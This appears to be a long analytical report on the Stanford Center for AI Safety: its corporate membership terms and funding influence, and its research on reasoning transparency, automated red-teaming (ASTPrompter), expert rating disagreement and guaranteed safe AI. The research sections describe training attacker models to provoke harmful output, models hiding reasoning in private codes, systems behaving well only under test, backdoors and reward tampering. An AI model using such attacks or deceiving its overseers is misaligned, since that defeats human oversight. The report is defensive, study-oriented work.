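| Annual fee | $100,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Help with recruiting students | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Part in research planning | None | Helps define a flagship project | None | One research theme | Two themes, helps define flagship projects |
| Seat on the advisory board | No | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Visiting scholar at Stanford | Extra fee | Included | No | Extra fee | Extra fee |

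The cheapest membership, Supporter, costs half as much as the early Associate membership but includes far less. Associate Members had full access to the center's research, faculty and students, while Supporters get invitations to events, a discount on some executive courses and a place for their logo. The invitation to the annual meeting may not be worth much, since the Stanford Center for AI Safety (2025) advertised that year's meeting as a free event on the university's public calendar.

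The top fee has stayed the same, but the listed benefits no longer include an advisory board seat, and a visiting scholar now costs extra. In August 2026, *Industry Affiliates Program*, the Stanford Center for AI Safety's web page for prospective members, listed the same three fees as before and a price of $75,000 for a visiting scholar. A company that wants everything an early Core Member could get for $300,000 would therefore pay $375,000 and still might not get the board seat. The center used to expect three years of membership from Core Members but now calls that the desired commitment, though companies renew annually.

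### Members and sponsors

In February 2026, the center listed only three corporate members. Torc and Accenture were Core Members, a name left over from the old terms, and NRI was an Associate Member. At the listed prices, the three would pay a total of $700,000 to $750,000 a year, and Stanford takes an infrastructure charge out of that.

Torc, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, develops self-driving software for heavy trucks. Accenture, a consulting firm, was also one of the first members of Stanford HAI's corporate affiliate program, where it planned to support faculty research on AI safety and trust. NRI is almost certainly the Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese consulting and IT company.

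The center's other sponsors are a more varied group:

- DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, are US government agencies.
- Ford, Siemens, GE Global Research and IBM are industrial and technology companies or, in GE's case, a corporate laboratory.
- The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy are nonprofit funders concerned with catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy has supported the center's work on alignment.

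The three members are companies that want to use AI in their own products or advise clients who do. None is a leading developer of language models. The list includes no amounts or dates, so it doesn't show how much the center depends on any of them.

### Who chooses the research

Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (2019) sets the main limits on members' influence. Members may suggest research, but the professors choose the topics, methods and people. Results must be available to both members and nonmembers, so a program that posts results behind a password must give the public access too. A member may pay more than its fee and ask for the extra money to support a particular research area or professor, but the program's director decides how to use it.

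Stanford University's *Guidelines* add that extra funding can't come with a statement of work or deliverables. Visiting scholars may work with professors in the program's general area but may not carry out a defined project for their employer.

The center also promises to release all its software under open-source licenses. This goes beyond the university's rules, which allow affiliate programs to include open-source terms only as an approved exception. Marabou's license, for example, lets anyone use and modify the software, including members' competitors.

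The center offers companies "direct influence on research direction". Strategic members work with professors to define flagship projects that address the company's "most pressing AI safety challenges". This is compatible with Stanford's rules if the company describes its problem and the professors decide whether and how to study it, though "direct influence" would then overstate the right to make suggestions. But a project built around one company's needs begins to resemble sponsored research, and under Stanford's guidelines a specific project of interest to a company and a professor should have its own research agreement. There is no evidence that the center has broken this rule, but it promises companies more than the rule seems to allow.

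The rules protect professors' freedom to publish their results better than their freedom to choose what to study. A member can't stop a professor from publishing an unwelcome result, but it can decline to renew. With only three members, the program would get about two-fifths of its fee income from each Core Member at the listed prices. Stanford may also deactivate a program that has fewer than two corporate members. Professors can refuse a project that a Core Member wants, but they have a financial reason to accept it.

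The center also tells companies that associating with its research will signal a commitment to responsible AI "to regulators, customers, and the public". The signal is weak because Stanford expects its programs to admit companies on equal terms if they meet the obligations of membership, and $50,000 is enough for a logo. A regulator can learn from the logo that a company supports safety research, but not that its products are safe.

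### From membership to research

Torc announced its membership in June 2025. It said in *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025) that it could sponsor and coauthor research and would have access to findings "as they happen". A coauthor knows the results months before the finished paper is available to everyone.

Jerry Lopez, who works on safety assurance at Torc, described two methods of interest in FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025). One compares images from the road with a model's training images, using a language model to spot anything unfamiliar, such as a tumbleweed or a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. Engineers can then add similar images to the training set. The other is adaptive stress testing. The joint paper on the commercial truck-driving system followed in 2026.

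That paper reported that the stress test could make the commercial system crash in nearly every run. Its publication is some evidence that members can't keep unfavorable findings secret, but it is only one case, and it can't show whether members influence which studies the center starts.

Kochenderfer's group had developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft years earlier, so Torc did not have to change the center's direction to get this research. Torc funded researchers who were already working on its problem and gave them a harder system to test.

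The link between NRI and Marabou is less clear. Wu and colleagues list their coauthor Teruhiro Tagomori under both Stanford and NRI Secure, NRI's cybersecurity company. They also thank the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a Ford project and several other funders for supporting the work of Tagomori and four coauthors. This would fit a visiting scholar whose employer was a member, but the paper doesn't describe Tagomori as one or mention NRI's membership. Someone from a member's group of companies therefore helped develop Marabou while affiliated with Stanford, but the paper doesn't show that membership paid for the position or that NRI influenced the work.

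### What research on industry funding has found

Companies fund a modest share of academic AI research, judging by the acknowledgments in papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent acknowledged industry funding and 51 percent public or nonprofit funding. These are minimum figures, because authors don't always name their funders. Industry-funded papers were three times as likely as those with other funding to be highly cited. This could mean that company money makes research more influential, or just that companies choose to fund prominent researchers.

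Financial ties look far more common when counted over whole careers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. It determined the funding of 36 professors at Stanford, 20 of whom had received a grant or award from a large technology company. With past employment and support during graduate school included, the figure was 32 of 37. The study could not classify many other professors, and it counted a single old award the same as continuous support. Its list of companies also leaves out Torc, Accenture and NRI, so these figures describe Stanford's computer science faculty more than the center's own program.

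Abdalla and Abdalla make the strongest case against such funding by comparing it with the tobacco industry's. American tobacco companies set up a council that gave hundreds of millions of dollars to independent scientists. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking, so the council could boast of its support for science while drawing attention away from those effects. Open publication would not have solved this, because the problem was the choice of projects. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can change what researchers study even if nobody intends it to. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect and don't claim that technology companies have the same intentions as the tobacco companies.

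*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen without any pressure on researchers, through what it calls "industrial selection". A company funds scientists whose methods and interests already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. Those scientists publish more, win promotion and train more students, so their approach spreads. Even an unrestricted gift can have this effect, because the company still chooses who receives it. In July 2026, for instance, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had given $25,000 to NYU's Alignment Research Group with no restrictions.

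The best measurements of a shift in topics come from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 articles in leading journals. They found that 49 percent had authors with recent ties to a social media company, but readers could identify such ties from only 20 percent of the articles. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms behave. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users, though the study can't prove that funding caused it.

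There is also a good case for affiliate programs, because university researchers seldom have a commercial driving system to test, and a method that works only on simple models may be useless to the people who build real trucks. Some critics of industry influence accept this. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues reject a complete separation of universities and industry, because collaboration gives researchers data they could not otherwise get and helps companies apply what they learn. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that company-sponsored studies are three times as likely to reach conclusions that favor industry, but he opposed a ban on affiliate programs and called for clear and transparent funding rules.

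For the center's work on vehicles, the benefits seem to outweigh the risks. Torc and the public both want to find a truck's failures before it goes on the road, and a collision in a simulator is hard to dismiss. Their interests may diverge over how safe the trucks must be, since Torc plans to launch driverless trucks commercially in 2027 and a delay would cost it money. A trucking company also has little reason to pay for research on what happens to truck drivers who lose their jobs, so the center would probably need government or nonprofit money for that.

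Outsiders could more easily judge members' influence if they knew what the members had asked for. Stanford requires each program to publish its members' names, fees and benefits, but not the projects that members suggest or the extra money they give. Programs must also tell the university about professors who have other ties to a member, such as consulting work or stock, but this requirement doesn't cover ties to companies that aren't members. Marco Pavone, one of the center's professors, also works for NVIDIA, which sells computing hardware for self-driving vehicles but was not on the center's list of members.

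## The center's research on language models

The center's professors were interested in the risks of advanced AI well before the center listed foundation models among its research areas. Open Philanthropy gave $6,500 in January 2020 for the travel costs of experts speaking at a seminar that Sadigh led, according to its *Stanford University — AI Safety Seminar*. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $153,820 for alignment research by Barrett and Scott Viteri, a Stanford student.

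Teaching changed too. Max Lamparth, a former postdoctoral fellow at the center, created a course called *Introduction to AI Safety*. Barrett is among the professors who advise his teaching, according to Stanford University's *Max Lamparth*. The Stanford University syllabus for autumn 2025 covers human preferences, interpretability, attacks on language models and the supervision of advanced AI, with guest lecturers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The center's older specialties are limited to one guest lecture on validation, by Sydney Katz, and one session on both formal methods and human-AI interaction.

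By February 2026, the Stanford Center for AI Safety had made foundation model safety one of its five research areas. The area covers how language models fail, abilities that emerge unexpectedly, alignment, resistance to adversarial inputs and safe deployment. The center's move into this area is still at an early stage. Only four of the 39 graduate students it lists give language models or alignment as their subject.

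### Answering from the reasoning alone

Language models often solve a problem better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. These steps may not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies had found cases in which a hint in the prompt biased the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and others in which changing the reasoning did not change the answer. The question is still part of the model's input when it answers, so the model can answer without using the steps it wrote.

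Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, took the question away. Barrett is one of the coauthors, and the center paid for part of the work. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, with a limit of 50 to 150 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes).
2. The program removes the question.
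3. The same model predicts the answer from the reasoning alone.

"Markovian" means that what happens next depends only on the current state, which here is the written text.

The verifiers Barrett works on take a finished network and try to prove something about it. Here, the system's design guarantees that information from any question can affect the answer only through the text. That guarantee doesn't make the text true, or even sensible, so the model still has to learn to write something useful.

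The reward for a piece of reasoning is

R = ln p(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln p₀(correct answer | old reasoning)

The model being trained supplies p, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies p₀ after writing the old reasoning for the same question. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with the new reasoning and 0.05 with the old, the reward is ln 12, or about 2.5.

The model writes several versions of its reasoning for each question. Training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The p₀ term is the same for every version, so it cancels out in this comparison and only makes the reward easier to interpret. Training also makes the model better at predicting the answer from a given text.

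A model could in principle cheat by inventing a private code, such as one in which the choice of synonyms encodes the answer. Viteri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

### The benchmark results

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version in the same way but let it see the question when it answered.

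| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

Hiding the question lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The difference is within the margin of error on three of the tasks. The drop exceeds the margin of error on GSM8K and is largest on MMLU, perhaps because the reasoning has to restate a long question and its answer choices within 150 tokens.

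The gains over the untrained model are less impressive than they look, because some of the improvement must come from learning to fit the format and the token limit rather than learning to reason. On MMLU's four-choice questions, the untrained model scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

The model's writing changed most clearly on the sums. Before training, the model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total. Afterward it kept a running total, so a reader could check each addition. However, Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved only 0.5 percent of the sums after the same training, though its score on GSM8K rose from 13 to 71.6 percent.

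### Whether the text matters

Viteri and colleagues tested whether the models used their reasoning by deleting tokens from it, replacing characters or digits, or cutting text from the beginning or end. They damaged between 20 and 100 percent of the text each time. Averaged over all the kinds and amounts of damage, the model that was given only its reasoning lost more accuracy than the other version on four of the five tasks: 25 percentage points more on ARC-Challenge, 11 on SVAMP, 5 on GSM8K and 4 on MMLU. On the sums, it lost 1.5 points less.

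They ran a similar test on Wikipedia articles. The model read 200 tokens, wrote 50 tokens of notes and predicted the next 100 tokens of the article. When a fifth of the notes were damaged, the log-probability of the correct text fell by 0.24 more in the notes-only version than in the version that could also see the article. When all of the notes were damaged, the gap was 0.98, so the probability fell by a further factor of about 2.7.

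Much of this follows from the setup, since removing all the reasoning leaves one version with the question and the other with nothing. The results for the sums are more informative than they seem, because replacing a fifth of the characters eliminated about half the correct answers in both versions. Even the version that could see the question depended heavily on its written steps. A model may have to use its reasoning when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, even if it can see the question. Hiding the question made the most difference on ARC-Challenge, where the version that could see it often answered correctly despite damaged reasoning.

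Viteri and colleagues also gave Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to three other models. As training went on, the reasoning became more useful to all three, including GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-2 could hardly decode a sophisticated private code, so this is good evidence that Llama wrote in ordinary language.

The result is weaker evidence that the steps matter, because in the examples that Viteri and colleagues print, the reasoning for math problems ends by stating the answer, which another model could copy. The damage tests on GSM8K fit this explanation. Cutting text from the end widened the gap between the two versions by 10.5 points, more than any other kind of damage. A stricter test would remove only the stated answer.

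### Informative but not necessarily honest

Viteri and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Their method makes the text sufficient for the answer, but the model could choose an answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. They consider this unlikely in practice because of the token limit and the penalty for unusual text. Their argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers, which the model can't do in one step, but much less so for a school science question, because a model that already knows the answer can state it in a few tokens.

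The training also rewards the right answer however the model reaches it. A false step doesn't lower the reward if the correct answer still follows, nor does a true but irrelevant remark raise it. Viteri and colleagues had not yet tested whether people can follow the reasoning or find mistakes in it.

An appendix to their paper discusses a harder case proposed by other alignment researchers. An AI system guards a diamond and watches it through a camera. People want to know whether the diamond is still there, but if they train the system on their own labels, it may learn to report what a person would believe after watching the video. Viteri and colleagues suggest rewarding messages that help a person predict what the camera will show next. This is appealing because anyone can measure how much a message helps without looking inside the model, whereas measuring truthfulness requires some knowledge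 of what happens inside it.

But a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The message "The camera will go on showing a diamond" would then be accurate and useful for predicting the video, but the owner would not learn of the theft from it. A system can therefore score well on informativeness while leaving out the most important fact.

### Stress testing with likely prompts

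Kochenderfer's group worked on adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely way a system fails, before it turned to language models. In software security and AI, *red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults. Automated red-teaming of language models often produces prompts that expose faults but that nobody would write, such as strings of near-nonsense. Adaptive stress testing was meant to avoid the same problem in simulations of aircraft and cars.

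In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained one language model, the attacker, to lead another, the defender, into writing harmful text. They kept the defender's weights fixed. Each test begins with a harmless exchange from Reddit. The attacker then adds text and the defender continues it, for up to three rounds.

The attacker's reward has three parts:

R = α × U(defender's text) + ζ × U(both texts together) + γ × (log p(attacker's text) / length)

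U is the probability that the text is unsafe according to Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies text by a fixed list of harms. The second part covers cases where two passages are harmless alone but harmful together. The last part is the average log-probability per token of the attacker's text, and γ sets its weight.

At each step, the attacker writes two continuations and the defender responds to both. The program ranks the continuations by reward, then trains the attacker to prefer the better one. Developers use closely related methods to train models on human preferences, but here the rankings come from a formula.

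Hardy and colleagues measured likelihood by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 40 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely ones. Text with low perplexity is text that the model finds unsurprising. The results against Llama 3.1 8B, converted here from logarithms, were:

| Source of the attacking text | Unsafe responses | Typical perplexity |
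|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 39 |
| Llama trained on text known to provoke toxic responses | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, another automated method | 5.7% | 83 |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots | 3.0% | 72 |
| Llama without any extra training | 2.6% | 21 |

ASTPrompter's success rate is about five times that of the next best method. Hardy and colleagues also describe its text as 2.1 times as likely as that method's, but this figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. The next best method produced slightly likelier text than ASTPrompter did.

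Perplexity rises from 21 for the model's ordinary text to 39 under the attack. The ASTPrompter paper describes this as almost no change, but perplexity is measured per token, so over 20 tokens a difference of this size makes the whole passage about 160,000 times less likely. ASTPrompter's text is much more natural than AdvPrompter's, but still much less natural than the model's ordinary text.

Changing γ to give likelihood less weight made the attacks succeed more often but made their text stranger. Yet for every method, the attacks with the lowest perplexity had the highest success rate. Natural text seems to work well, but an attacker trained only for success produces less of it.

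### What likelihood means for text

The probability in the reward comes from the defender, so it measures how likely the defender would be to generate the attacking text, not how likely a person would be to write it. When Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, they used a model based on radar data to estimate the probabilities of pilots' maneuvers. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a model of what its users type. ASTPrompter also divides by length, so a long passage can score as well as a short one even though the exact long passage is far less likely to occur.

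Hardy and colleagues tested models that had learned to continue text but had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. This choice was reasonable because they wanted examples that developers could use early in training. But such a model tends to continue a text in the same tone, and they acknowledge that many of the attacks were polarizing, sexual or full of stereotypes. Their definition counts an unpleasant reply to an unpleasant text as a failure, much as Koren and colleagues' definition counted the self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian who walked into it.

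The transfer tests support the same conclusion. Hardy and colleagues trained attackers from four models and tested each one against all four as defenders. The attacker built from Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, produced average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 against every defender. The one built from TinyLlama, a much smaller model, produced none above 0.07. The scores depended far more on the attacker than on the defender, so they are weak evidence of which defender is safer.

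The method looks more promising as a source of training examples. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2, which had no prior safety training, to prefer ordinary text over the attacker's. The average unsafety score of its responses fell from 0.160 to 0.076 in one test and from 0.082 to 0.046 in another. They call the experiment preliminary. GPT-2 is also a very old and small model, and they did not report whether the training made it worse at anything else.

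### Search without proof

Like the earlier aircraft work, ASTPrompter defines failure explicitly, accounts for how likely a failure is, and uses an algorithm to search for failures.

The search serves a different purpose for Llama than for ACAS X, which fails so rarely that random simulation may find no failures at all. Llama without extra training produced an unsafe response in 2.6 percent of the tests even when nobody was trying to provoke one, so a hundred random tests would probably have shown that it could fail. The search is useful here mainly because it produces many failures from which a model can learn. A chatbot with stronger safety training should have fewer ordinary failures, and the search would again be needed to find them.

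Neither project tries to prove that a language model behaves well for all inputs in a given range. One obstacle is size, since the best verifiers fail on many queries even for tiny transformers. Another is that there is no obvious range to check. An inequality can specify that an aircraft is distant, but nobody has one that picks out all polite questions about medicine, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one.

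Kochenderfer is extending the search with an automated framework for evaluating language models through adaptive stress testing, a project in the AI Safety Science program of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, according to the organization's *Mykel Kochenderfer*. Houjun Liu, who worked on ASTPrompter, was due to speak at the center's October 2026 meeting about using the method to make language models safer, more secure and "less deceptive", according to the program in the center's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*.

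Deception would be harder to detect than harmful text. A classifier can often recognize harmful text from the passage alone, but an evaluator looking for deception also has to know what the model had reason to believe, which the passage may not show.

### When experts disagree about failure

Llama Guard scores each text based only on its content, not on who is reading it or why. Asking experts is a natural remedy, and Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works in mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Jafari is the center's executive director, and Kochenderfer is a coauthor of the paper.

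The researchers wrote messages that people with various mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected 360 responses from four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, using the same instructions and scoring guide.

The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in the ratings come from the responses and close to 0 when they come from the raters or from chance. The values ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually regard as the minimum acceptable. On one factor, a related measure was negative, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

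The three psychiatrists disagreed most about responses concerning suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Some were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

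Developers usually average such ratings and train on the result. But a response that all three psychiatrists rate 3 has the same average as one they rate 1, 3 and 5, even though one psychiatrist considers the second response very bad. Adding raters would make the average more precise but would not resolve the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend methods that preserve the differences between experts.

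Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession would divide. They also rated single responses, without the history and body language that clinicians normally have. They might agree more if they rated whole conversations. Even so, the study shows that training, instructions and a common scale do not guarantee a usable definition of failure.

This is a serious problem for stress testing, because the search needs a score to maximize. If an engineer defined a chatbot's failures by the strictest psychiatrist's ratings, the search might return hundreds of responses that the other two would accept. Separate searches under each psychiatrist's standard would at least distinguish the failures that all three recognize from the disputed ones. Someone would still have to decide what the chatbot should do in the disputed cases, even with a better search algorithm.

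## Guaranteed safe AI: whether engineering proof can serve alignment

Before engineers certify a machine as safe, they usually specify what it is, where it will operate and what must not happen there. For example, an aircraft collision-avoidance system chooses among five advisories, operates only when aircraft encounter each other, and must keep them at least 500 feet apart. The engineers then have to show that the forbidden event is impossible or sufficiently rare. According to *Science of Safe AI*, safety in control engineering has traditionally meant that a system that starts within a set of safe states never leaves it. By this definition, a drone that never hits the ceiling is safe, whatever else it does.

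Alignment researchers fear systems that nobody can describe so completely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) explain this fear on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They expect AI to surpass people in every capacity, including science, business and war. They argue that such an AI would very likely pursue its own goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones.

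Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, summarize the main reasons for concern:

- A developer has to give an AI system some formal statement of its task, and such statements tend to differ from what the developer meant.
- Even if the statement is right, the system may learn a different goal. A system that earns rewards for pleasing people could take control of the rewards instead.
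- Greater intelligence is a large advantage in a conflict of interests, so people would probably lose a conflict with much more intelligent systems.

Engineers are familiar with misstated tasks, such as a specification that a car can satisfy by always braking and never moving. But a braking controller has no goals that could differ from its specification, and it doesn't plan. Errors in the engineer's model matter more when the system does plan. Gusts of wind are no more likely to occur where the model is wrong, but a planning system that would gain from an error may find and exploit it.

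Barrett told the Future of Life Institute that existential risk is among the center's concerns. In addition to doing alignment research with Viteri, Barrett co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 16 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes giving advanced AI the kind of guarantee that engineers give aircraft. It lists Barrett as one of nine contributing authors, not as a lead or core author, so it does not state the center's own program.

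### A specification, a world model and a verifier

Under the proposal, developers would deploy an advanced AI system only with a quantitative safety guarantee that other people can check. Producing one takes three components:

- The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
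- The *verifier* shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, and provides a proof or a bound as evidence.

In the simplest case, the guarantee is that for every world W that the model allows,

P(the system violates the specification in W) ≤ p

A full proof makes p equal to 0. The verifier needs the world model because safety usually depends on what happens after the system produces an output. Without it, the verifier can check only open-loop properties, like the ten that Reluplex tested on the ACAS Xu networks, and those properties did not prevent collisions.

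The AI system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how developers trained the system or on whether anyone understands its internals. This makes the proposal relevant to alignment, because a system that had learned the wrong goals could still be safe to use, as long as the specification and the world model were good enough for the verifier to block every harmful output.

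Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so level 4 on one doesn't correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments by a group of people | Improvised tests |
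| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Random tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
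| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Same, but searching the most suspicious areas first |
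| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues call for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. By these definitions, adaptive stress testing is at level 4, while an UNSAT answer from a sound neural network verifier is at level 9. The proofs for TaxiNet use a level 9 verifier, but their world model is at level 1 because a trained image generator stands in for the camera.

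### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide enough confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Someone could also give a model a hidden backdoor that testers have no practical way to detect unless they know the trigger. A deployed system may also face attackers who are better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.

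The paper accepts that tests can support a numerical claim. In its example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. This estimate is somewhat generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of passing the test. It also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

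The argument for proof most specific to alignment concerns a system that recognizes when people are testing it. If it behaves well only during tests, more tests of the same kind will make its developers more confident in a false conclusion. A proof of good behavior on all inputs would cover the ones that occur after deployment, so it would hold even if the system could tell tests from deployment.

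Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing, since tests are cheaper and available now. They use the history of bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. However, bridge builders could test their theories against many real collapses, and nobody wants to rely on similar failures to learn about advanced AI.

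### From aircraft to a power grid

Collision avoidance fits the proposal well. The specification forbids near midair collisions, the world model consists of equations of aircraft motion and assumptions about sensors and pilots, and the verifier is reachability analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer had combined all three for their own collision-avoidance systems five years before the paper appeared.

Even there, the world model required a compromise. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers can allow for a set of possible human behaviors, and require the proof to cover each one, instead of predicting behavior exactly. A broader set is more likely to include what actually happens, but fewer useful properties hold for every behavior in it. The HorizontalCAS proof uses a narrow set, covering only an intruder that flies straight.

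A power grid is a harder case. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a research program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations. Part of the task is easy to specify. Suppose that a grid should run at 50 hertz, and that x, its deviation from this frequency, must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. In an invented world model, the controller removes a fifth of the deviation at each step. Changes in supply and demand then add a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction:

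next x = 0.8 × x + w

If x is between its limits of −0.5 and 0.5 now, the next x can be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5, and for the same reason at least −0.5. A grid that starts within the limits therefore never leaves them, so checking a single step proves safety for all time. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 acts as a certificate, because anyone can check it without simulating the grid.

Real grids have far too many variables to do a calculation like this by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 revision of ARIA's plan, Ammann concedes that a direct proof for a neural network controlling a grid may not be tractable. Ammann instead proposes training a second network as the certificate. This network would calculate a number from the state of the grid, and if that number always changed in the right way from one step to the next, the grid would be stable. Such a function is hard to find but much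 easier to check.

A certificate cannot prove that the disturbances stay below 0.1, because that limit is an assumption in the world model. Five disturbances of 0.15 in a row would push the frequency from 50 hertz to just above 50.5, even though the proof contains no mistake. The real size of the disturbances depends on the weather, equipment faults and people's habits. Dalrymple gave the example of a lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand.

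The specification is also incomplete. In a shortage, someone has to decide whether a factory or a suburb loses power first. Dalrymple and colleagues require the specification to express society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after public deliberation. Aviation has long had a settled definition of a near midair collision, but people who could lose their electricity may never agree on who should lose it first.

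An AI agent is harder to verify because it can do more than adjust a few settings. It might negotiate with suppliers, write software or send instructions to repair crews, and a proof about frequency doesn't cover the effects of those actions. An engineer could block all outputs except the settings that the world model covers. This would work, but the agent would then be little more than an ordinary controller. To let the agent send messages, the engineer would need a model of how people respond to what they read.

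### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves illustrate the difficulty with the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to find beliefs in a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, and even experts with a common scoring guide may disagree, as the three psychiatrists did.

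Replacing harm with something easier to measure creates another problem. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A grid agent required to keep complaints about power cuts below a certain number could comply by making it harder to complain. The better the agent is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

One reply in the paper is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. That is true, but mistakes in a guarantee can be more dangerous because a regulator who has accepted a proof may stop looking for bad behavior. A developer who trains a chatbot on imperfect ratings can still check for it afterward.

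The better reply is that some valuable specifications are simple. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a permitted time. These limited properties are at level 3 on the specification scale. They don't require a definition of harm, and they would restrict an AI system whatever its goals were.

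Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behavior are theoretical as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This result alone can't settle the matter, because the problem Reluplex solves is also NP-complete, and the best verifiers now answer every ACAS Xu query in the annual competition. Young's broader argument from information theory, which concerns specifications of things outside the system, is more relevant to "harm".

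### When the world model is wrong

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* concentrates on the world model. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. Engineers have known of these limits for decades, so Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification for AI have mostly dismissed them.

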